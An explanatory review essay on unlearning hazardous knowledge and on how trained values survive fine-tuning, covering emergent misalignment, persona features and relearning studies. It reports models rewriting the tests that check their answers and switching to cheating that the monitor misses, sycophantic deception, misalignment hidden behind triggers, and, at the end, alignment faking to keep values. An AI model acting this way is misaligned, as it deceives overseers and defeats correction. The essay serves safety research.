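Ordinary safety training tries to change a model's disposition. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) explains that it leaves a capability in place and trains the model to judge from each request whether to use it, while unlearning tries to remove the capability altogether. *SoSBench* (2025), a test of hazardous scientific requests, found that only a small share of models' harmless answers came from ignorance. In most cases, the model seemed to know the answer but declined to give it.

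### How to tell hidden knowledge from lost knowledge

Someone who has forgotten their school French usually relearns it faster than a beginner learns it. Researchers use the same idea to test unlearning by briefly retraining the model on the subject it is supposed to have lost and comparing its progress with that of a model that had never been trained on the subject. If the unlearned model learns much faster, some of the knowledge was probably still in its weights.

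Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used a stricter test. They retrained unlearned models on some of the "removed" facts, then asked about others that nobody could work out from the first set. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on these other facts. The retraining had not taught them these facts, so the information must still have been in the weights.

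Retraining a model on unrelated material can sometimes restore what it had unlearned. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a study in which training on ten unrelated examples restored most of a model's hazardous capabilities. The study concluded that existing methods mostly obscure knowledge instead of removing it, and are about as easy to undo as ordinary safety training. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) warns that a company could accidentally undo unlearning while adapting a model to a harmless task.

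A low test score is weak evidence that a model has forgotten something. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) points out that a small change near the end of the model's computation can sharply lower its test score without damaging the internal features that encode the knowledge.

### Training against outputs or activations

The simplest way to unlearn is to train the model to do badly on the unwanted material and well on everything else. One method, gradient difference, makes this quantity as small as possible:

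loss on material to keep − loss on material to remove

Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text. One unlearning method trains the model to minimize the loss on the material to keep minus the loss on the material to remove. If those losses are 2 and 3, the difference is −1. Raising the second loss to 6 lowers the difference to −4, so training pushes the model to predict the unwanted material badly. A related method, maximum entropy, trains the model to assign equal probability to every possible next token when the unwanted subject comes up.

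Representation misdirection, or RMU, pushes the model's activations at certain layers in a random direction when the text concerns the unwanted subject. For other text, it keeps them close to what they were.

Lee, Foote and colleagues tried all three methods on small models that had learned arithmetic (*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, 2025). They wanted to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. After maximum entropy training, a model got 1.3% of multiplication and division problems right and 80% of addition and subtraction problems. RMU did worse, with 6.8% and 62%. With all three methods, the models quickly regained the unwanted skills when the researchers retrained them.

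To test whether these methods fall short because they don't change behaviour thoroughly enough, Lee and colleagues trained one model on English and Korean, and another of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs, on both Korean and English text, until the two models' outputs were nearly indistinguishable. The bilingual model still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. This is the clearest evidence that behaviour alone can't show whether knowledge has been removed, since two models can behave almost identically while one retains a language in its weights.

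### Copying the outputs into a fresh model

Lee and colleagues also trained a model with random initial weights to copy the English-only model's outputs. The copy learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. Companies already use this method, called distillation, to make smaller, cheaper models.

There is usually no model that never saw the unwanted material, so the researchers trained fresh models to copy unlearned ones instead. The copies relearned the material more slowly than the unlearned models did, and in some cases almost as slowly as models that had never seen it. The copies seem to pick up the unlearned models' behavior but not their hidden abilities.

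Training a fresh model is expensive. The researchers' cheaper method, UNDO, damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × random number

With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, a weight of 0.5 and a random number of 1 give 0.2 + 0.06 = 0.26. A higher α damages the model more, so repair takes longer, but the unwanted skill is harder to bring back. At its strongest, UNDO was as resistant to relearning as retraining from scratch on filtered data, and it used 60% to 80% of the computing.

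Those results come from small models and artificial tasks. UNDO also slowed the return of hazardous knowledge in Google's Gemma-2-2B, but the model scored 4.88% lower on a broad test of knowledge, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

### Leaving the material out

A model can't have hidden knowledge of something it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing biology documents that might help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter used a list of key terms and removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage.

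The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times what models protected by later training could withstand. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid a protection that worked by disrupting activations. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities from filtering.

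They admit that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run many more. Good retraining data may be harder to get. The dataset they used, a fairly harmless stand-in for the real thing, was part of a project that cost over $200,000.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens rather than whole documents from the training data, to keep medicine out of models with up to 1.8 billion weights while preserving biology. The largest model predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 when whole documents were removed. To catch up with an ordinary model on medical text, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much retraining as one treated with RMU. Token filtering slightly reduced the model's knowledge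 of biology but did not harm other subjects.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using what it reads in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' models did well on hazardous questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) argues that models could also rebuild a dangerous capability by recombining harmless knowledge. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), researchers do not yet know when this happens or how much harmless text it takes. The same paper also mentions a study in which one kind of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download.

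### Building in a part to delete

Filtering depends on finding nearly all of the unwanted text. Another approach keeps the text but controls which weights it can change. During training, each example produces a gradient, a list of small changes to the weights that would improve the model's prediction. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a method that blocks some of these changes so that examples about biology, for instance, change only a chosen set of weights. Engineers delete that set after training.

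Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested an improved version on a model with 254 million weights, which they trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 units in the feed-forward block for biology. They also trained models on filtered text and treated another with RMU, then measured how much retraining it took to restore each model's biology to normal:

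| Method | Retraining steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU after ordinary training | 50 | 13 million |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Also leaving out medicine, chemistry and the environment | 350 | 92 million |
| Reserving a part for biology and deleting it | 350 | 92 million |

The deletable part made training on general knowledge about 5% to 6% less efficient. Some of the model's resistance to relearning may come from its being slightly weaker overall. In the later stages of retraining, it relearned biology at about the same rate as an equally weak model trained without biology articles.

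The main advantage appears when the labels are wrong. Shilov and colleagues trained another small model on English and Spanish stories, aiming to remove the Spanish, and left 20% of the Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the part of the model reserved for Spanish, the rest had learned only as much from the 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000, or 0.7% as many. Once the reserved part starts to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish seems to change mostly that part too.

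Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built four removable parts into one model, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A company could give virologists a version that includes virology and everyone else a version without it. The model performed nearly as well as an ordinary model on general text. After a part was removed, a small amount of retraining on its subject taught the model about as much as it would have taught a model that had never seen that subject. Maximum entropy unlearning mostly failed the same test.

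The researchers also trained models with only half of the data labelled. They scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict text on a removed subject equally well. The model with removable parts scored 0.60 and the filtered model scored 0.85, so the filtered model had retained more knowledge of the subject. When all the data was labelled, the two methods gave similar results at every size from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

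### Why the separation may have to come first

Brain damage rarely affects only one function. In one reconstruction of Phineas Gage's injury, described in *Understanding Emotions*, the iron rod damaged nerve fibres in the front of the temporal lobes as well as in the frontal lobes.

Engineers can target a change much more precisely than a brain injury does, but an ordinary trained model may not hold the knowledge in a part they can cleanly remove. The same weights contribute to many abilities, and Hase and colleagues found that tracing where a model stores a fact did not reveal where to edit it. Engineers can avoid this search by choosing, before the model learns the knowledge, a part to hold it that they can later delete. Success with this method therefore doesn't show that ordinary models keep virology, or values, in one place.

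It also means deciding in advance what to remove. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that some abilities may overlap too much for any method to separate. For example, a model that knows nothing about how viruses infect cells will be a poor assistant to someone designing a vaccine. Roland and colleagues' largest model was also far smaller than today's leading systems, and they don't know whether the separation lasts through the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

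### Could removing a capability damage values?

A model may need knowledge of harm to avoid causing it. If it has never learned that a certain gas is poisonous, it might help someone release the gas indoors even though its concern for people is unchanged. This resembles the case of the man who still knows that it is rude to bore a guest but can't tell when the guest is bored.

Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others, with partly reassuring results. The token-filtered model refused new medical questions twice as often as the ordinary model, without refusing other questions notably more often. However, a model whose training data had whole medical documents removed refused non-medical questions almost as often as medical ones. Filtered models also had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A model might therefore learn to avoid a whole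 subject it knows nothing about, but not to distinguish the dangerous questions within it from the harmless ones.

Unlearning a good disposition can do wider damage. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that removing a model's refusals in one area can make it behave badly in others, though adding training examples from the affected areas largely prevented this. But that experiment removed a safeguard rather than knowledge, such as knowledge of viruses. The main experiments on removing knowledge measured prediction, factual recall or refusal, so it is unknown whether the models' moral judgment changed.

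### Can a bad disposition be unlearned?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering training data seems more effective at keeping out broad areas of knowledge than at preventing narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of the training text, whereas a model can be rude or go along with a harmful request without knowing anything precise. In some earlier studies, models trained without toxic text were easier to trick into bad behaviour, perhaps because they had learned less about what to avoid.

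*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* makes the stronger claim that removing knowledge alone can't reliably change a model's values, because those values emerge from everything the model knows. Adding text may work better. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on extra documents about AI systems behaving well, and the models' misalignment scores fell from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened the effect but did not eliminate it.

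A deletable part of a model can also absorb a bad habit as the habit forms. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained a model with 8 billion weights on arithmetic puzzles that it could cheat on, for example by rewriting the test that checked its answer. When the researchers penalised the only kind of cheating that an automatic monitor caught, the model switched to another kind and cheated on about 26% of attempts.

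The researchers then let detected cheating change only a part of the model that could be deleted. Before deletion, the model cheated on up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards it almost never cheated. In a version where cheating was impossible, it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than at the start. When the researchers deleted the same part without having steered the cheating into it, the model still cheated about 22% of the time. However, in some settings the model learned only to cheat, and useful skills can end up in the deleted part. The method also stops a habit from forming, which is probably easier than removing an existing one.

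In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) tried to remove an existing habit of deception from two models, each with 32 billion weights, while keeping the models' knowledge. The models often answered a neutral question correctly but endorsed a user's mistake when instructed to please the user. Tang and Khanna first trained them to give the same answers under that instruction as they gave without it.

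This nearly eliminated the deception, but the models had partly learned to ignore their instructions. They stopped keeping secrets, for instance about a surprise, and broke harmless rules about how to write. Scores in mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed, so the usual tests would have missed the damage. The researchers' improved method, PACT, trains a model to acknowledge the pressure in its written reasoning before answering honestly, and gives it practice in following legitimate instructions. These are the results for one model, QwQ, with deception measured by an automatic check:

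| | Original | Simpler method | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers | 71% | 1% | 3% |
| Secrets kept, out of 30 | 27 | 2 | 28 |
| Harmless instructions followed | 94% | 75% | 94% |
| Deceptive answers after ten retraining steps | no comparable figure | 65% | 59% |

So it is possible to remove a bad disposition without obvious damage to related good ones, but the removal was shallow. Ten examples of deception on new questions brought the two PACT models back to 72% and 78%. The same number of examples made the original models give in on only 44% and 31% of the questions where they had resisted. The old habit apparently came back more easily than a new one formed, which suggests it was still there. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, since the original models may have resisted on those questions because they were surer of the answers.

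Tang and Khanna made the removal hold better by simulating the retraining during unlearning. With the simpler method, this kept deception at 4% and 11% after ten retraining steps. But those models' reasoning took even less account of the user, and for QwQ the protection failed after twenty-five steps.

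## How well learned values withstand further training

Further training can bring back bad behaviour that engineers have removed, as Tang and Khanna found with deception. It can also damage a model's good behaviour, even on subjects that aren't in the new examples.

### From insecure code to harmful advice

For *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. In each example, a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied insecure code without mentioning the flaw. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new tasks, but it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. When a user complained about their husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. The researchers, who first reported this effect in February 2025, call it emergent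 misalignment.

To measure it, the researchers asked the model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model scored each answer for harm from 0 to 100, and the researchers left out incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers chose the questions, so these figures don't show how often such a model would misbehave in everyday use.

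Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore think the intention behind the examples matters more than the code itself. Someone who secretly adds flaws to another person's program probably means harm, and the model seems to have learned to behave like such a person.

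They also compared the insecure-code models with models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. The latter complied with such requests but did not become broadly malicious, whereas the insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests. This looks like a double dissociation, although it came from two kinds of training rather than damage at two sites. A company that tested only whether its model refused harmful requests could miss emergent misalignment.

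### Persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They fine-tuned it on insecure code or on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Then they compared the activity of about 2.1 million features, or patterns in its activations, before and after the fine-tuning. They tested the effect of strengthening each of the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.

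The most effective feature was called "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the bad behaviour of the fine-tuned models. Its activity also separated all the misaligned models in the main comparison from all the aligned ones. This activity began to rise when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the models still passed the behavioural tests.

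Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict huge amounts of text. If it is later trained on examples of bad advice, it can fit them easily by making a villainous character more prominent, which also brings out the character's other habits.

Fine-tuning weakened some features too. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) describes one that is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Restoring this feature alone brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested, and the answers stayed coherent. But suppressing such features in the original model often caused little misbehavior. They seem to protect a model against bad tendencies, though other things also keep it good. An experimenter who only removed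 components from a healthy model might therefore have dismissed these features as unimportant.

### Do different bad examples cause the same change?

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, calculated a direction for misalignment from a model's activations on aligned and misaligned answers. Removing the direction found in one fine-tuned model also reduced misalignment in models fine-tuned on other data. But when the researchers induced misalignment by training only a very small set of extra weights, those weights learned a different direction. It had a similarity of 0.04 to the one calculated from activations, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

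In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo and colleagues asked why a model trained on bad advice about one subject becomes broadly misaligned instead of learning to give bad advice only on that subject. They had to add a penalty during training to get the narrow result. The broad change fits the bad examples better than the narrow one, and small disturbances are less likely to undo it.

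Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared attention heads. They fine-tuned three copies of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on different kinds of bad advice and picked the five heads in each that contributed most to its misalignment direction. Three of the five were the same in every copy. The researchers then replaced the output of the five heads with what the original model would have produced:

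| Bad advice about | Misaligned answers after fine-tuning | With the five heads restored | With random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

So the change was partly localized, more clearly for finance and sports than for medicine. But the test used only nine questions, and all three copies started from the same model and learned from the same kind of example, a user asking for advice.

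In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice in an Olmo model had a similarity of 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Erasing the medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while erasing the direction taken from the insecure-code model raised them to 15.28%. Engineers therefore can't make every model safe by erasing the same direction.

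Li and colleagues also doubt that these models have simply become evil characters. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 test questions was from the fine-tuning examples. The closer a question was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Models that were only told to act evil showed no consistent pattern. This is evidence against a complete change of character, but a character that appears mainly in situations similar to the fine-tuning examples would fit both sets of results.

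### Comparison with brain damage

A stroke destroys tissue, whereas fine-tuning only adjusts weights. If Wang and colleagues are right, GPT-4o could already produce the harmful behaviour before anyone fine-tuned it, because it had learned to write dialogue for villains. People who suffer vmPFC damage as adults don't change as dramatically, and they still rarely approve of harming someone for their own convenience.

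*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) presents the effect as an erosion of safety training, which would make it more like a loss. But erosion can't be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues found the same effect in a base model that had never had safety training. The base model gave misaligned answers more often than the version trained to follow instructions when the test questions resembled programming tasks. Wang and colleagues also found that training on bad advice affected a GPT-4o without safety training about as much as the ordinary one.

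Misalignment caused by fine-tuning is also much easier to reverse than a lesion. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4o that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. After about 120 examples of secure code, its rate of misaligned answers fell from 17.7% to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on good health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5%. The closest parallel among the patients is the man whose offending stopped when surgeons removed his tumour.

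### Misbehaviour that standard tests miss

Recovery can be less complete than it looks. The model that Wang and colleagues retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not returned to their original level. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples at first seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. After matching the lengths, the researchers could still repeatedly misalign and realign models.

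In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether misaligned behaviour survives further training in situations that resemble the original training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the prompt asked for an answer written as code, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for a model that had never been trained on the insecure code. That rate is low, but a model that answered millions of such prompts would still give thousands of misaligned answers.

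Mixing the good examples in with the bad ones worked much worse. A GPT-4o model fine-tuned on 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversation gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard test, but 25.0% of the time with the code-like prompt. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. One model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

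The standard questions, like the interviews that EVR passed, seem to lack the conditions that trigger the bad behaviour. But engineers who know what a model was trained on can often guess which conditions to try.

### Models that describe themselves as harmful

The patients whom Barrash and colleagues studied had little insight into how they had changed. Misaligned models seem to do better. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they scored the models' answers to 320 provocative prompts and asked the models to rate themselves, for instance as good or evil. The averages below run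 from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful):

| | Original models | After bad examples | After good examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia: harm in answers | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Trivia: self-rating | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Code: harm in answers | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Code: self-rating | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Across all the models, harm scores and self-ratings correlated at 0.79. The harm scores use the worst of ten answers to each prompt, so they overstate the harm a typical user would see.

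Asking a model about itself may therefore help detect a problem but is a poor way to confirm that the problem is gone. After retraining, the trivia models rated themselves almost as harmless as the originals, although their answers were still much more harmful. The gap was mainly in the two smaller sizes; in the largest, the harm score fell from 0.80 to 0.18.

It is also unclear whether the self-ratings involve any insight. A model that has learned to answer trivia questions wrongly might call itself evil just because that is the wrong answer. This explanation works less well for the models trained on code, whose self-ratings also rose. To test it, researchers could train a model to give wrong answers without making it harmful, then see whether it still calls itself evil.

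### Drifting back towards pretraining

Companies usually teach a model to be helpful and safe after pretraining, with far less data. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that this makes the later lessons fragile. They compare a model to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. In their theory, when a small amount of new training disturbs a model,

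size of dataset × change in how well the model fits it ≈ the same for every dataset

If the pretraining text is 1,000 times as large as the safety data, further training changes the model's fit to the safety data about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining text. The derivation simplifies how the data are distributed, so the exact ratio matters less than the general prediction that a model will tend to keep what it learned from the larger dataset.

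To test the idea, the researchers trained two models, with 2 billion and 7 billion weights, on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on the largest number of safe answers were the safest at first, but they deteriorated fastest and ended up less safe than the others. Their higher starting point would explain the faster decline, but not why they ended up less safe. The decline then levelled off, as would be expected if the models were returning to their pretrained behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining, although the largest model in this comparison had only 7 billion weights.

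The theory might also help explain why emergent misalignment is so easy to reverse. The bad examples also make up a small dataset, so what a model learns from them should be as fragile as what it learns from a similar number of good ones.

Training a model on unsafe answers is a harsher test than the fine-tuning most companies do. Ji and colleagues cite earlier findings that training on harmless examples can also weaken safety behaviour. Wang and colleagues saw GPT-4o become mildly misaligned after five to ten steps of training on harmless text written by people, but it also became slightly incoherent, so the training may have disturbed the model as a whole. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) suggests that the examples that differ most from what the safe model would have said do much more damage than others. If so, a company could protect a model by leaving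 those examples out. These findings don't show how much safety a typical commercial model loses when a customer adapts it to a new job.

### Values taught during pretraining

If later lessons are fragile because pretraining outweighs them, developers could try teaching values during pretraining. Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up only about 1% of the pretraining text. They then gave all their models the same further training in following instructions and behaving safely, with more than 2 million example conversations. The extra documents still made a difference after this training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

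The earliest lessons don't necessarily last longest. The researchers also trained a model on such documents only in the final 1% of training before the safety stage, using about a tenth as many. After the safety stage, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, against 13.2% for the model trained on them throughout. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, so the two-point difference may be chance. Before the safety stage, the late documents had the larger effect.

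Misaligned behaviour learned in pretraining did not reliably last either. Adding documents about misbehaving AI systems throughout pretraining raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51%. But after safety training, that model did better than the one trained without the added documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that behaviour a model has already learned to recognise may be easier to correct through later training.

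Teaching values in the same way as the rest of the model's knowledge, through a large and varied body of text, seems to matter much more than when the teaching happens. This differs from the pattern in people, where Taber-Thomas and colleagues found more acceptance of self-serving harm after vmPFC damage in childhood than in adulthood. But their patients had lost part of the brain that may do the learning, whereas every model in this experiment could learn normally throughout.

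This evidence is limited because the models only had to choose between two actions, one of them misaligned, on each test question. They were too small to carry out long tasks, so nobody knows whether the difference would show in their behavior.

### Resisting tampering and accepting correction

Tice and colleagues report that the values taught in pretraining persisted through later fine-tuning on harmless material but did not protect the models against emergent misalignment. A modest number of bad examples can evidently undo even values that last through ordinary fine-tuning.

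One defence, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that bad behaviour is expected. The instruction then explains the bad examples, so training on them is less likely to make the model behave badly in general. Dubiński and colleagues found that this greatly reduced misalignment on ordinary prompts, but instructions resembling the one used in training could bring it back. In some models, a harmless instruction to seek the truth could do the same. The problem was smaller when a model learned from answers it had written itself. With the original instruction in the prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's.

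Neither inoculation prompting nor Tang and Khanna's simulated retraining protects a model completely. A method that did make values hard to change would also make flaws in them hard to fix. Suppose a company trains a model to protect privacy, then discovers that it won't tell an ambulance crew about an unconscious patient's allergies. If a few hundred examples can change the model's values, the company can fix this in an afternoon, but someone with bad intentions could do damage just as quickly. Values that resist all fine-tuning would resist the company's repair too, because training examples affect the weights in the same way whoever supplies them.

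How serious this is depends on who can change the weights. A company that keeps them private can leave the values easy to correct and control who can fine-tune the model. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can retrain a copy, and the company can't correct the copies other people already have. Resistance to tampering is therefore more useful in a published model, and making the values hard to change is less of a drawback there if the company has found any mistakes in the values before release.

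Keeping the weights private would not help if the model itself resisted correction. Tice and colleagues discuss the possibility that a model recognises it is being trained and pretends to have the intended values to keep its own. They suggest, but have not tested, that a model may be less likely to acquire a bad goal and then protect it if its values are already close to the intended ones when safety training begins.
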